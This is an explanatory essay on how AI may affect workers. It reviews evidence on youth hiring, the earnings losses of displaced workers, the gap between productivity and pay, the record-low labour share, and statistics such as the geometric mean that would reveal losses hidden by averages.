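Two reviews of this research reach different conclusions. Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups "premature". It notes that exposed occupations also differ from others in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic and how easily the work can be done from home, and that chief executives would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit they hired too many people. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, finds it plausible that other factors drove the decline around 2022, but considers an effect of AI more plausible by 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them.

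SIEPR's view now seems more reasonable. Brookings reviewed the 2025 version of the ADP study, and hiring has not recovered since, even though interest rates have fallen. Evidence from firms that adopted AI and from the type of AI use also points to AI as a cause, though neither is conclusive.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the rise in youth unemployment is due to AI. In a study reported by Higher Ed Dive, the economists Rodgers and Kassens link about a third of the rise among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. But employers that want AI skills may be hiring different people rather than replacing people with AI.

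It is also unclear how many of the young people who missed out on these jobs are out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without a degree. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. Many of the graduates whom firms in exposed occupations didn't hire may therefore have found other work, though possibly outside their field, since someone who trained as a programmer and now waits tables counts as employed.

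## What job loss costs the people who bear it

Someone who loses her job to AI may lose far more than most workers gain from it, and average pay can still rise. Suppose that 100 workers each earn $50,000. AI raises the pay of 99 of them by 1%, or $500. The last one loses her job and finds another that pays 30% less. The mean change is

(99 × 1% − 30%) / 100 = +0.69%,

and median pay rises by 1%. So does pay at the 10th percentile. Economists might call this concentrated harm, a large loss borne by a group too small to show in the average or the median. If three workers out of 100 lost 30%, the mean would still rise slightly, by 0.07%. It turns negative only with the fourth.

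Most of what economists know about the size of such losses comes from layoffs that had nothing to do with AI.

### How large the losses are and how long they last

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) tracked the quarterly earnings of workers in Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986. Those who left their firms had worked there for at least six years. The main results cover people who left firms that had shrunk by more than 30%, because few of them are likely to have quit or been fired for poor work. Six years after leaving, they earned $1,500 a quarter less than they would have earned otherwise, an estimate based on similar workers who kept their jobs. The loss was 25% of their old pay and had hardly narrowed since the third year.

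Such a loss is easy to underestimate. These workers' earnings began to slip three years before they left, so an estimate based on only one year of earlier pay data would have been almost 50% smaller. People who kept their jobs at the shrinking firms also fell behind workers elsewhere, so using them as the comparison group makes the loss look about 20% smaller.

Pennsylvania's weak economy explains only part of the loss. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the loss would have been 30% smaller if the whole state had done as well as Philadelphia. Factory workers who left manufacturing earned 38% less than expected, compared with about 20% less for those who found another factory job. All these figures leave out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages in the state, so they exclude some of the people who did worst.

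In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter studied men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The men were 50 or younger and had worked for at least three years at a firm with at least 50 employees. The data came from American Social Security records for 1974 to 2008, which include years with no earnings.

| When the layoff happened | Loss in the first year | Loss 10 to 20 years later |
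|---|---|---|
| During an expansion | 25% | About 10% |
| During a recession | 39% | 15–20% |

Over 20 years, the losses add up to 1.4 years of former pay if the unemployment rate was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. These totals discount later losses by 5% a year, so a dollar lost ten years on counts as 61 cents. A layoff in an average year cost these men 12% of their future earnings.

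Many people could suffer a loss of that size before the mean change turned negative. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that Goldman Sachs estimates AI could displace 6% to 7% of American workers over the next decade. Suppose that 7% of workers lost 12% of their future earnings and AI raised everyone else's by 1%. The mean would still rise by 0.09%, and the median individual change would be a gain of 1%.

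The 12% is probably too high for the average person who loses a job. Davis and von Wachter note that many layoffs, perhaps most, cause little financial hardship, and they chose men with steady jobs at larger firms because such men have more to lose. Comparing them with men who kept their jobs for at least the next two years may also exaggerate the loss, because some of the laid-off men would have left anyway. However, the research Davis and von Wachter build on found similar losses with other comparison groups.

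### How unevenly the losses fall

An average loss can mislead in the same way as an average gain. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate loss for each of 15,500 people who worked at West German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005. It compares each person with up to 20 workers of the same sex, education, industry and occupation, weighted so that their combined earnings matched that person's earnings before the closure. Each estimate is unreliable on its own, but together they give an idea of how much losses vary.

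The mean loss over five years was 1.26 years of pay, but the most common loss was 0.28 years, a little over three months. Nearly a quarter of the workers earned more than their comparison group. Hanushek and colleagues conclude that a few people suffer catastrophic losses while most recover quickly.

Their own figures don't quite support the second half of that claim. When they divide the workers into tenths by size of loss, the six tenths with the largest losses, which include the median worker, do not on average return to their earlier earnings path within the five years. Small losses cluster together, which makes a small loss the most common outcome even though most losses are not small. Davis and von Wachter likewise report that the median American loss is about as large as the mean. Some of the largest German losses may be overstated, because people who became self-employed or went to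 work for the government count as earning nothing.

It is hard to predict who will lose most. Age, education, sex, occupation, place and employer together explain only 17% of the differences between the German workers' losses. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, had more success predicting losses after Swedish closures. On average, earnings fell by 24% at first, and about a third of that loss remained after ten years. The tenth of workers with the largest losses predicted by a machine-learning model lost almost 50% of their earnings, about eight times as much as the tenth with the smallest predicted losses. Losses were larger for older workers at every level of education and for less educated workers at every age.

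Both results can be right. Machine operators who are 58 and live in small towns have a large average loss, but one may find a good job within a month and another may never work again.

### When a machine takes the job

Losing a job to technology seems worse than losing it for other reasons. Goldman Sachs' economists followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations and identified those who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking. Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew 5 percentage points less than those of other people who lost jobs, and nearly 10 points less than those of people who never did. Many moved into more routine work, probably because the technology that eliminated their jobs also made their skills less valuable.

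Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the others, which the economists take as a reason to worry less about new graduates. But the study covered only people who already had jobs, so it provides little evidence about graduates whom firms never hire.

Most automation doesn't close a firm, though. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, by James Bessen and three co-authors, uses data on Dutch firms from 2000 to 2016. It compares workers already at a firm when its spending on automation jumped with workers at firms that automated later. Workers at the automating firms became more likely to leave and spent more days out of work. Over five years they lost roughly a tenth of one year's pay on average, while daily pay for those in work hardly changed.

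That is far less than the German workers lost, but the Dutch average includes everybody who kept their job. If the whole loss had fallen on one worker in ten, each would have lost about a year's pay.

#### The telephone operators

In the early 1900s, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the national network, so callers no longer needed an operator to connect them. Cities switched over at different times, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that had automated with cities that hadn't yet.

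Automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs. But young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job, because offices hired more clerical staff and service businesses such as restaurants grew. The employment rate of young women alone would therefore not have shown any harm from automation.

The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next using family trees, since many had changed their surname when they married. Ten years later, operators in cities that had automated were more likely than other operators to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work. The new jobs went mostly to people who had not lost the old ones, so optimists and pessimists about automation can both cite this case correctly.

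### Places that lost from trade with China

Losses can also be concentrated in particular places. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared American local labour markets that faced different amounts of competition from Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. Places that made furniture or toys, which China began to export in huge quantities, faced more competition than places that made things China didn't. To exclude changes that were purely American, the economists predicted each place's exposure from the growth of China's exports to other rich countries. The more exposed places ended up with higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing jobs.

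This method compares places with each other, so it can't detect a benefit that reached all of them, such as cheaper goods. *Slicing the Pie* (2023), by Simon Galle and two colleagues, estimates the total effect. It groups Americans by place and education and finds that trade with China raised average real income by about 0.2%, but that the worst-hit groups lost up to five times as much as the average gain, which a national average wouldn't show.

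Job losses from AI may be spread more widely. Brookings points out that highly exposed office and clerical jobs are not especially concentrated geographically. A clerk who loses her job could therefore live near many other employers, unlike a furniture worker in a town whose factories have all closed.

### Which exposed workers could adapt

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to estimate in January 2026 who would cope worst if AI did cost them their jobs. They scored 356 occupations, covering 96% of the workforce, on four things that research on layoffs has linked to recovery:

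- the median worker's savings, after debts and leaving out homes, businesses and cars
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, especially growing ones
- how densely packed with jobs the places are where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

They put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weight and ranked the occupations. An occupation ranked 14 scores higher than the occupations of only 14% of American workers. They then compared these ranks with the exposure scores from Eloundou and her co-authors.

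| Occupation | Workers | Exposure | Adaptability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 965,000 | 58% | 30 |
| Web developers | 79,000 | 64% | 97 |
| Marketing managers | 385,000 | 60% | 100 |

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptability. More attention has gone to the 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce, who are in both the most exposed and the least adaptable quarters. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of these workers are women.

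The 6.1 million figure is less precise than it looks. It covers ten occupations, and the first three in the table account for more than 80% of it. Raising the cutoff from the 25th to the 30th percentile would add receptionists and three smaller occupations, bringing the total to about 7.4 million. Each occupation also gets a single rank, so a 30-year-old secretary with savings in Chicago is ranked the same as a 60-year-old secretary without savings in rural Oklahoma.

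The exposure scores date from 2023 and depend on which AI model applies the scoring rules. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three newer models applied the same rules, and the highest model average was 3.6 times the lowest. The 6.1 million is also not a forecast of layoffs. Medical secretaries, for example, have so far used AI much less than their exposure would suggest.

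### How AI could differ from earlier layoffs

There are good reasons to think that workers displaced by AI might lose less than the workers in these studies. Many of the American layoffs happened in recessions, when other jobs were scarce. The workers most exposed to AI also tend to have more savings than average. And firms can shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave, which spares existing staff, though not the people who would have been hired.

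But workers displaced by earlier technologies could usually move into other kinds of work. Young women who would once have become telephone operators took office jobs instead, and clerical jobs are now among the most exposed to AI. The younger workers in the Goldman Sachs study recovered partly by moving into more analytical jobs, which AI may also be able to do.

The adaptability ranks can't capture this danger. Manning and Aguirre measure how transferable an occupation's skills are with

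transferability = Σ (jobsⱼ × similarityⱼ × (1 + growthⱼ)) / Σ (jobsⱼ × (1 + growthⱼ)),

where j stands for each occupation a worker could move to. Suppose there are two, with a million jobs each and similarities of 0.9 and 0.5. The score is 0.7. If AI then halves the number of jobs in both, the score is still 0.7, because it measures how well a worker's skills fit the remaining jobs, not how many jobs remain. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are most useful when few occupations shrink at once, and that the supply of jobs could matter more than a worker's own characteristics if AI hits related occupations together.

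I would add speed to this if the evidence allowed, but nobody yet knows how fast AI will replace whole jobs.

### Whether the winners pay the losers

In the example with 100 workers, the winners could easily compensate the loser. She loses $15,000 a year, so each of the other 99 would have to pay her about $152 and would keep $348 of their $500 gain. Economists often treat a change as an improvement if such a payment is possible, even if nobody makes it. That is a reasonable test of whether the total has grown, but without the payment she still loses 30% of her income from work.

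In practice, governments have compensated workers for only part of what they lose. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that government payments rose in the places hit by Chinese imports, but the increase covered only about a tenth of the lost income. Little of it came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, and Congress let it lapse in 2022. American unemployment benefits normally last six months at most, while the losses can last 20 years. Even in Sweden, which has a much more generous welfare state, Athey and colleagues found that the workers with the largest losses now bear more of them than they used to.

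Deciding whom to help is difficult. Athey and colleagues suggest that a government able to use only two characteristics should give priority to older workers in routine occupations. That would do better than choosing by age alone. But *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) warns that any such rule will miss many people with large losses and help many who would have been fine without it.

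A government could instead wait to see who loses, then pay them part of the difference between their old and new wages, which is called wage insurance. It would help someone whose pay falls from $50,000 to $35,000, but not people who don't find another job, which is how the worst-hit workers in Sweden lost most of their income. They would need longer unemployment benefits or help finding work. Retraining may help some of them. In the Goldman Sachs study, the wages of people who retrained within three years grew about 2 percentage points more over the decade, though these people may have been more determined or employable to begin with.

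Money can't make up for all the harm from job loss. Davis and von Wachter cite research linking it to worse health and earlier death among workers, and to lower educational achievement among their children.

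## From national productivity to the median wage

Most people keep their jobs when a new technology arrives. What matters to them is whether growth in national productivity ends up in their pay. An exact formula connects the two:

median real pay = productivity × labour share × (median pay / mean pay) × (output prices / consumer prices).

The labour share is the part of national or business income that goes to workers. The rest goes to owners of capital. Pay and productivity are both measured per hour, and real pay is pay adjusted for changes in prices.

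If an hour of work produces $100 worth of goods and services and the labour share is 56%, mean pay is $56 an hour. If the median worker earns three quarters of the mean, median pay is $42. Statisticians adjust productivity for the prices of everything the economy produces, including machines and exports, while workers spend their pay on consumer goods. If consumer prices rise faster than output prices, an hour's pay therefore buys less than the productivity figures imply.

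Now suppose that productivity rises by 10% and the other three terms all slip a little.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | $100 | $110 | +10% |
| Labour share | 56% | 55% | −1.8% |
| Mean pay | $56 | $60.50 | +8.0% |
| Median pay / mean pay | 0.75 | 0.7275 | −3% |
| Median pay, before the price adjustment | $42 | $44.01 | +4.8% |
| Output prices / consumer prices | 1 | 0.99 | −1% |
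| Median real pay | $42 | $43.57 | +3.7% |

The median worker's pay rises by little more than a third as much as productivity, even though each of the three changes is small. Any one of them would have to be very large to cancel the whole gain by itself. For example, the labour share would have to fall from 56% to 50.9% if the other two factors stayed constant.

The formula is true by definition, so it can't explain why any of the terms changed. AI could affect all four at once. The formula also compares the median worker before the change with the median worker after it, who may be a different person. It leaves out anyone who has lost their job.

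### The American record since 1979

The Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap*, updated in July 2026, tracks productivity and typical pay back to 1948. It measures typical pay as the average pay and benefits of production and non-supervisory workers, who make up about 80% of the private workforce. Its productivity measure subtracts depreciation, because the cost of replacing worn-out machines isn't income for anybody. The percentages below come from its quarterly figures.

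| Period | Productivity | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1948 to late 1979 | +117% | +91% |
| Late 1979 to early 2026 | +93% | +34% |
| Late 1995 to late 2000 | +9.3% | +6.5% |
| Late 2002 to late 2007 | +10.4% | +1.7% |
| Late 2022 to early 2026 | +7.3% | +5.1% |

Productivity grew by about a tenth in both the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, but typical pay grew almost four times as much in the earlier period.

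Since ChatGPT's release, typical pay has kept up with productivity fairly well by recent standards. But part of the 5.1% rise in typical pay is a recovery from 2022, when inflation pushed real pay down. Since early 2021, productivity has risen by 6.2% and typical pay by 2.6%.

The institute's "typical pay" is itself a mean, so it can mislead too. It jumped by 5.3% in the second quarter of 2020, almost certainly because so many low-paid people lost their jobs in the lockdowns and dropped out of the average. Over longer periods it seems to be a good stand-in for the median. Mishel and Bivens (2021), in *The Productivity-Median Compensation Gap in the United States*, found that productivity grew 43 percentage points more than median pay between 1979 and 2017, and the institute's series shows the same gap for those years.

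Some analysts deny that there is much of a gap between growth in productivity and growth in pay. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Workers’ Compensation*, an older analysis from a conservative think tank, productivity had risen by 81% since 1973 and average pay by 78%. It objects to comparing only some workers' pay with all workers' productivity, and to adjusting the two with different measures of inflation.

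These figures are compatible with the Economic Policy Institute's because they measure something different. Comparing average pay with productivity at the same prices leaves only one term of the formula, the labour share. Workers as a group kept nearly all of their share over those years, but highly paid people could still have received most of the increase. The objection about prices also has less force against the institute's current chart, which is built so that the whole gap comes from unequal pay and the falling labour share. In the institute's earlier work on 2000 to 2014, those two factors explained 80% of the gap and prices explained the rest.

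### Whether pay still responds to productivity

A widening gap could mean that productivity growth no longer helps typical workers, or that it still helps them but something else is holding their pay down. Jacob Greenspon, Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers tried to determine which in the International Productivity Monitor (2021). They compare pay to the water in a bucket and productivity growth to a hose filling it. If the water level hardly rises because the hose is leaking, opening the tap further won't do much, but if the bucket is leaking, more water will still raise the level or at least slow its fall.

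The three economists tested whether American pay grew faster when productivity grew faster, using three-year averages and controlling for unemployment. An extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.6 to 0.8 points more growth in average pay and 0.5 to 0.7 points more in median pay. Productivity gains therefore still seem to raise typical pay, and other forces holding pay down seem to explain most of the gap between the two.

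Here is how that fits with the gap. Suppose productivity grows by 1.5% a year, each point of productivity growth adds 0.6 points to median pay growth, and other forces, such as weaker unions, subtract 0.7 points. Then

median pay growth = 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.2% a year.

After 40 years, productivity is up 81% and median pay only 8%. If productivity had grown by 2.5% a year, median pay would have grown by 0.8% a year and ended up 38% above its starting level. A chart of the first case would wrongly appear to prove that productivity doesn't matter for pay.

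Since 1976, productivity has grown much more slowly in Canada than in the United States, but median pay has grown about as fast, mainly because pay inequality rose less in Canada. The Canadian data are too noisy to show whether median pay responds to productivity.

The Economic Policy Institute's *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings* responds to an earlier paper by Stansbury and Summers, which found that the response of pay to productivity was 0.6 for production and non-supervisory workers both before and after the mid-1970s. The institute doesn't dispute that productivity may have been pushing pay up, but it objects that a response "all else equal" is little use to workers when other conditions changed. For example, unemployment averaged 1.8 percentage points higher in 1975–2014 than in 1950–1973, and high unemployment goes with slow pay growth. In the institute's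 version of the analysis, pay would have grown by 2.5% a year in the earlier period even without the measured influences, and by roughly zero in the later one.

By the end of the reply, the two sides hardly disagree about the past, but Stansbury and Summers stress that faster productivity growth would help, while the institute stresses that it won't be enough. The institute has blamed policies that weakened workers' bargaining position. Stansbury and Summers's analysis doesn't establish what the forces other than productivity were.

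The institute also found that when the boom of the late 1990s is excluded, the response after 1975 drops to 0.3 and is no longer statistically significant. This is the more serious problem for applying the result to AI, because much of the evidence that typical workers benefit from faster productivity growth seems to come from one period, when unemployment was also unusually low.

A response of 0.5 to 0.7 is an average over whatever caused productivity to grow in the past. The International Productivity Monitor paper mentions that a technology could raise productivity by replacing workers, which would hold down their pay. If AI replaces workers more than earlier technologies did, a point of productivity growth from AI will raise the median wage less than a point from something like better roads.

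### The labour share at a record low

In the third quarter of 2026, the labour share of American businesses outside farming was 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay was 49.6% of gross domestic income, with corporate profits at a record share. The 49.6% figure covers the whole economy and leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, so the difference between the two percentages does not show a fall over time.

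Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The recent rate is only slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

Little of the latest productivity growth has reached workers. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.4% and average real pay by 0.7%. By the formula, changes in the labour share and the price ratio must together account for the other 1.7 points or so. That gap doesn't include any difference between mean and median pay. Part of the gap is unrelated to technology, because oil prices pushed up inflation in the spring and summer.

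### How much of this is due to AI

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks most of the productivity gains came before AI. Daco attributes the gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and firms hiring less after overhiring in the pandemic. In his account, AI has so far mainly concentrated profits in fewer firms.

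The labour share is the simpler case, because the gap between productivity and typical pay had been growing for about four decades before ChatGPT. It is less clear whether productivity growth sped up when AI arrived, because the answer depends on the starting date. In the Economic Policy Institute series, productivity grew by about 1.4% a year in the three years before ChatGPT's release and 2.2% a year since. But productivity had jumped in 2020 and slipped back in 2022, so the later growth started from a low point. From early 2021 to early 2026, growth averaged only 1.2% a year.

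Time savings give a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed to productivity growth. In the Census Bureau's survey, they came to about 2% of the average worker's week. If people had filled all of that time with equally useful work, it would explain roughly a quarter of the 7.3% rise in productivity since late 2022. The true contribution from time savings is probably smaller, but AI's total effect could be larger because the calculation leaves out better work, new products and jobs that software has taken over completely.

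Spending on data centres also adds less to measured output than its size suggests. Roytburg notes that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Statisticians count an imported computer as investment but then subtract it as an import, so buying it adds nothing to GDP.

### How gains reach the owners

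A company that uses AI to cut its costs without cutting its prices makes more profit. It can pay this out as dividends, use it to buy back shares or invest it, and all three tend to benefit shareholders. Some of the saving goes to the AI supplier, whose shareholders may also gain, and to chip makers and data centre owners. Share prices can also rise years before any profit arrives, because investors expect it. These increases make shareholders richer but don't count as national income, so the labour share doesn't reflect them.

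How much this matters for inequality depends on who the owners are. In the US, the bottom half of households own less than 3% of wealth, the top 10% own 59%, and the top 0.1% own 15%, according to Federal Reserve governor Barr's speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026).

Suppose that 100 households have a total income of $10 million and the labour share falls from 56% to 55%. That moves $100,000 from workers to owners. If the households receive that money in proportion to their wealth, the richest ten get an average of $5,900 each, and the poorest fifty get an average of less than $60. A household with $50,000 in wages loses about $900. The real division is probably more unequal, because many families' wealth is mostly their home, which doesn't earn them a share of business profits. Pension funds spread the gains somewhat more widely, and taxes on profits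 can too.

Barr adds that wealth compounds when owners reinvest their returns, so a temporary rise in profits can have lasting effects. He also says AI might concentrate ownership further, because developers with more data and computing power build better models and can use them to develop the next ones. He presents this as one scenario, not a forecast. In another, competition turns AI into a cheap commodity that any small business can use.

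### Narrower pay gaps and wider wealth gaps

Wage inequality and wealth inequality can move in opposite directions. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an IMF working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), combines a model of tasks with data on households' pay and assets. Earlier automation raised both kinds of inequality. In the model, AI could reduce wage inequality because it displaces some high earners. But high earners also own more capital, so they gain more when returns on it rise.

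For example, a lawyer might earn $200,000 in pay and $50,000 from investments, and a clerk might earn $50,000 and have no investments. AI then lowers the lawyer's pay to $180,000 and raises the investment income to $90,000, while the clerk's pay stays the same. The lawyer's pay has fallen from 4 to 3.6 times the clerk's, but the ratio of their total incomes has risen from 5 to 5.4, so whether inequality fell or rose depends on whether a study measures wages or total income.

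The effect on wealth is especially strong when firms in the model can choose how much AI to adopt. Automating highly paid work saves the most money, so firms adopt far more AI than they otherwise would, and their owners collect the savings. Rockall and colleagues conclude that models that take adoption as given may understate the conflict between efficiency and equality.

Two things could weaken the fall in wage inequality. First, AI also seems to complement much of what high earners do, which would raise their pay. The model in Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* predicts wider pay gaps between occupations for a similar reason. Second, the people AI displaces from well-paid professions may not be rich. Most of the graduates who aren't getting junior jobs have no investments to make up for the lost wages.

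Meng and Chen studied the same tension in a model from the March 2026 version of their paper. AI makes workers more alike in what they can produce, which narrows pay gaps between people doing the same work. But it may also make a firm's other assets more valuable, such as its data, its computing power and the way it organises its work. In the model,

profit is proportional to K^(η / (1 − γ)),

where K stands for these assets, η measures how strongly output depends on them, and γ, set at 0.55, measures how strongly it depends on labour. They estimate that AI raises η from 0.14 to 0.32, so the exponent rises from 0.32 to 0.72. Before AI, a firm with twice the assets of its rival made about 25% more profit. With AI, it makes about 65% more. If the exponent ever exceeded 1, the leading firms' assets would grow faster in percentage terms too, and the gap would keep feeding itself.

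AI's effect on inequality depends on what kind of product it becomes. If using it well takes more capital than traditional production does, as it might with proprietary models, the leading firms' advantage grows. If anyone can get it cheaply, for instance because good models are free to download, that advantage shrinks, and AI clearly reduces inequality in the economic model. These two cases closely resemble Barr's two scenarios.

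The share of profit that firms pass on to their staff also affects pay inequality. At the share Meng and Chen use, a firm with twice its rival's assets pays otherwise similar workers about 4% more before AI and 10% more with it. More sharing moves money from owners to workers, but it makes pay less equal across the workforce because only people at the most profitable firms benefit.

Overall, the model implies almost no change in inequality. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), rises by 0.005. This result is not evidence about inequality, because it was one of the six figures to which Meng and Chen fitted the model, so the model was bound to come close to it. They also acknowledge that other plausible values for profit-sharing turn the rise into a fall. The model is useful for showing what the outcome depends on, but we can't use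 it to determine which regime we are in.

### When cheaper goods make up for flat pay

People whose pay doesn't rise can still gain if AI makes what they buy cheaper. Someone on $20 an hour works five hours to buy $100 of shopping. If the price drops to $95, she needs 4 hours and 45 minutes, and her real pay has risen by 5.3%. Pensioners and people out of work also benefit, though wage statistics don't include them.

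The formula already includes lower prices in median real pay, so adding them again would count them twice. But it leaves out free services. Barr mentions tutoring, coaching and help with writing or programming, which used to be available mainly to people with money or connections. If a free chatbot gives a family something close to a private tutor, the benefit barely shows up in official figures, so even an accurate figure for median pay understates what the family has gained from AI.

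The size of the gain from lower prices depends on what people buy. If a household spends 10% of its budget on services that AI makes 20% cheaper to provide, and firms pass on the whole saving, the household's cost of living falls by 2%. A poorer household that spends more of its budget on rent and food, and only 5% on those services, saves 1%. If firms keep half the saving as profit, both figures halve.

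Roytburg writes that the US treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve both expect AI to push prices down. Even if they are right, overall prices may not fall, because the Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation and could respond by lowering interest rates. The gain would then show up as pay rising faster than prices.

So far, companies seem to have kept a good deal of their savings. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.8% at American corporations outside finance, while profits per unit rose by 18.7%. We don't know how much AI contributed to either change. It may also be too early to expect lower prices. Daco points out that in the 1990s a few leading firms took the first gains from computers. Cheaper software then spread through the economy, and wages rose afterwards. But AI needs far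 more capital and may not follow the same timetable.

Lower prices also do little to make up for a lost job. If a worker's pay drops from $50,000 to $35,000 and her cost of living falls by 2%, the lower prices are worth about $700 a year to her, compared with the $15,000 she lost in pay.

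## Which statistics would reveal harm that averages hide

A worker whose pay has dropped from $50,000 to $35,000 is hard to find in official statistics, because median pay and national income can both rise while her pay falls. AI can cause a worker to lose her job, keep her from getting one, lower her pay in the job she has, or raise profits while her pay stays flat. An indicator that detects one of these effects usually misses the others, so which figures would show a worker's loss depends on how it happened.

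### Five indicators compared

| Indicator | What it would detect | How soon in the US | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles within each occupation | Growing pay gaps among people who still do the job | A year or more | People who left the occupation or never got in |
| Hiring by age | Fewer openings for beginners | About two months, with payroll records | What became of the people nobody hired |
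| Earnings of people followed after job loss | How large the losses are and how long they last | Several years | People who never had the job |
| Share of workers whose real pay fell | How many people lost, however much others gained | A year or more | Why their pay fell |
| National income by income group | Gains that go mainly to shareholders | A year or more | Losses of individuals within a group |

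Pay percentiles are the easiest of these statistics to misread. In an occupation where hourly pay is spread evenly from $20 to $40, the 10th percentile is $22 and the median is $30. If employers dismiss everyone who earns less than $22 and leave all other pay unchanged, the 10th percentile rises to $23.80 and the median to $31, even though a tenth of the workers have lost their jobs. Percentiles are therefore useful only when reported with the number of people employed.

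Hiring data broken down by age can reveal a problem that the unemployment rate doesn't. SIEPR reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. By that measure exposed workers have done no worse than others, even though payroll records show a 19% gap in young people's employment. One reason for the discrepancy is that surveys assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation, so she isn't counted in either group.

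Data that follow people after they lose a job show harm to a different group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer. This is consistent with the evidence on young workers, because layoffs can hurt older workers most while a hiring freeze hurts beginners most. A government that tracked only layoffs or only hiring would overlook one of these groups.

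The share of workers whose real pay fell comes closest to what most people mean by harm, but inflation strongly affects it. Consumer prices rose by 3.8% over the year to October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so anyone with a 3% raise took a real pay cut, whether or not AI affected their pay. Counting only large falls, say of more than 20%, and comparing workers in exposed occupations with others would be more informative. In the earlier example of 99 workers who gain 1% and one who loses 30%, the share with large falls rises by one percentage point, while the mean, the median and the 10th percentile all improve.

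Breaking national income down by income group would show gains that aren't paid as wages. If the top tenth of households receive 40% of all income, and their income grows by 6% while everybody else's grows by 1%, national income grows by 3%, three times the rate for the other nine tenths of households. But a group's total income can rise while some of its members' incomes fall, and households move between groups from one year to the next.

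### An average that gives losses more weight

Another approach is to keep a single average but give more weight to people on low pay. The simplest average of this kind is the geometric mean, which multiplies everyone's pay together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of people:

geometric mean = (pay₁ × pay₂ × … × payₙ)^(1/n).

In an earlier example, five workers each earned 50, and after AI arrived they earned 90, 55, 55, 50 and 20. The mean rose by 8% and the median by 10%. For the geometric mean, divide each worker's new pay by her old pay and multiply the results:

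1.8 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.87.

The fifth root of 0.87 is 0.973, so the geometric mean fell by about 3%, from 50 to 48.6. It fell because the worker whose pay dropped from 50 to 20 would need a 2.5-fold raise to get back to 50, and nobody else's pay rose by nearly that much.

This builds in a value judgement, which is that the same proportional change in pay matters equally whoever it happens to. An extra $100 for someone on $20,000 then counts as much as an extra $500 for someone on $100,000. The ordinary mean has a value judgement in it too, because it counts every dollar the same no matter who gets it. Economists can adjust the weight on low pay with a number, ε, that they call inequality aversion:

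weighted average = [(pay₁^(1−ε) + … + payₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε)).

With ε = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and as ε approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean.

| ε | Average after AI | Change from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary mean) | 54.0 | +8% |
| 0.5 | 51.4 | +3% |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 48.6 | −3% |
| 2 | 42.6 | −15% |

So whether these five workers are better off on average depends on ε, and data cannot settle which value of ε is right. A statistical office could publish results for several values and let readers choose.

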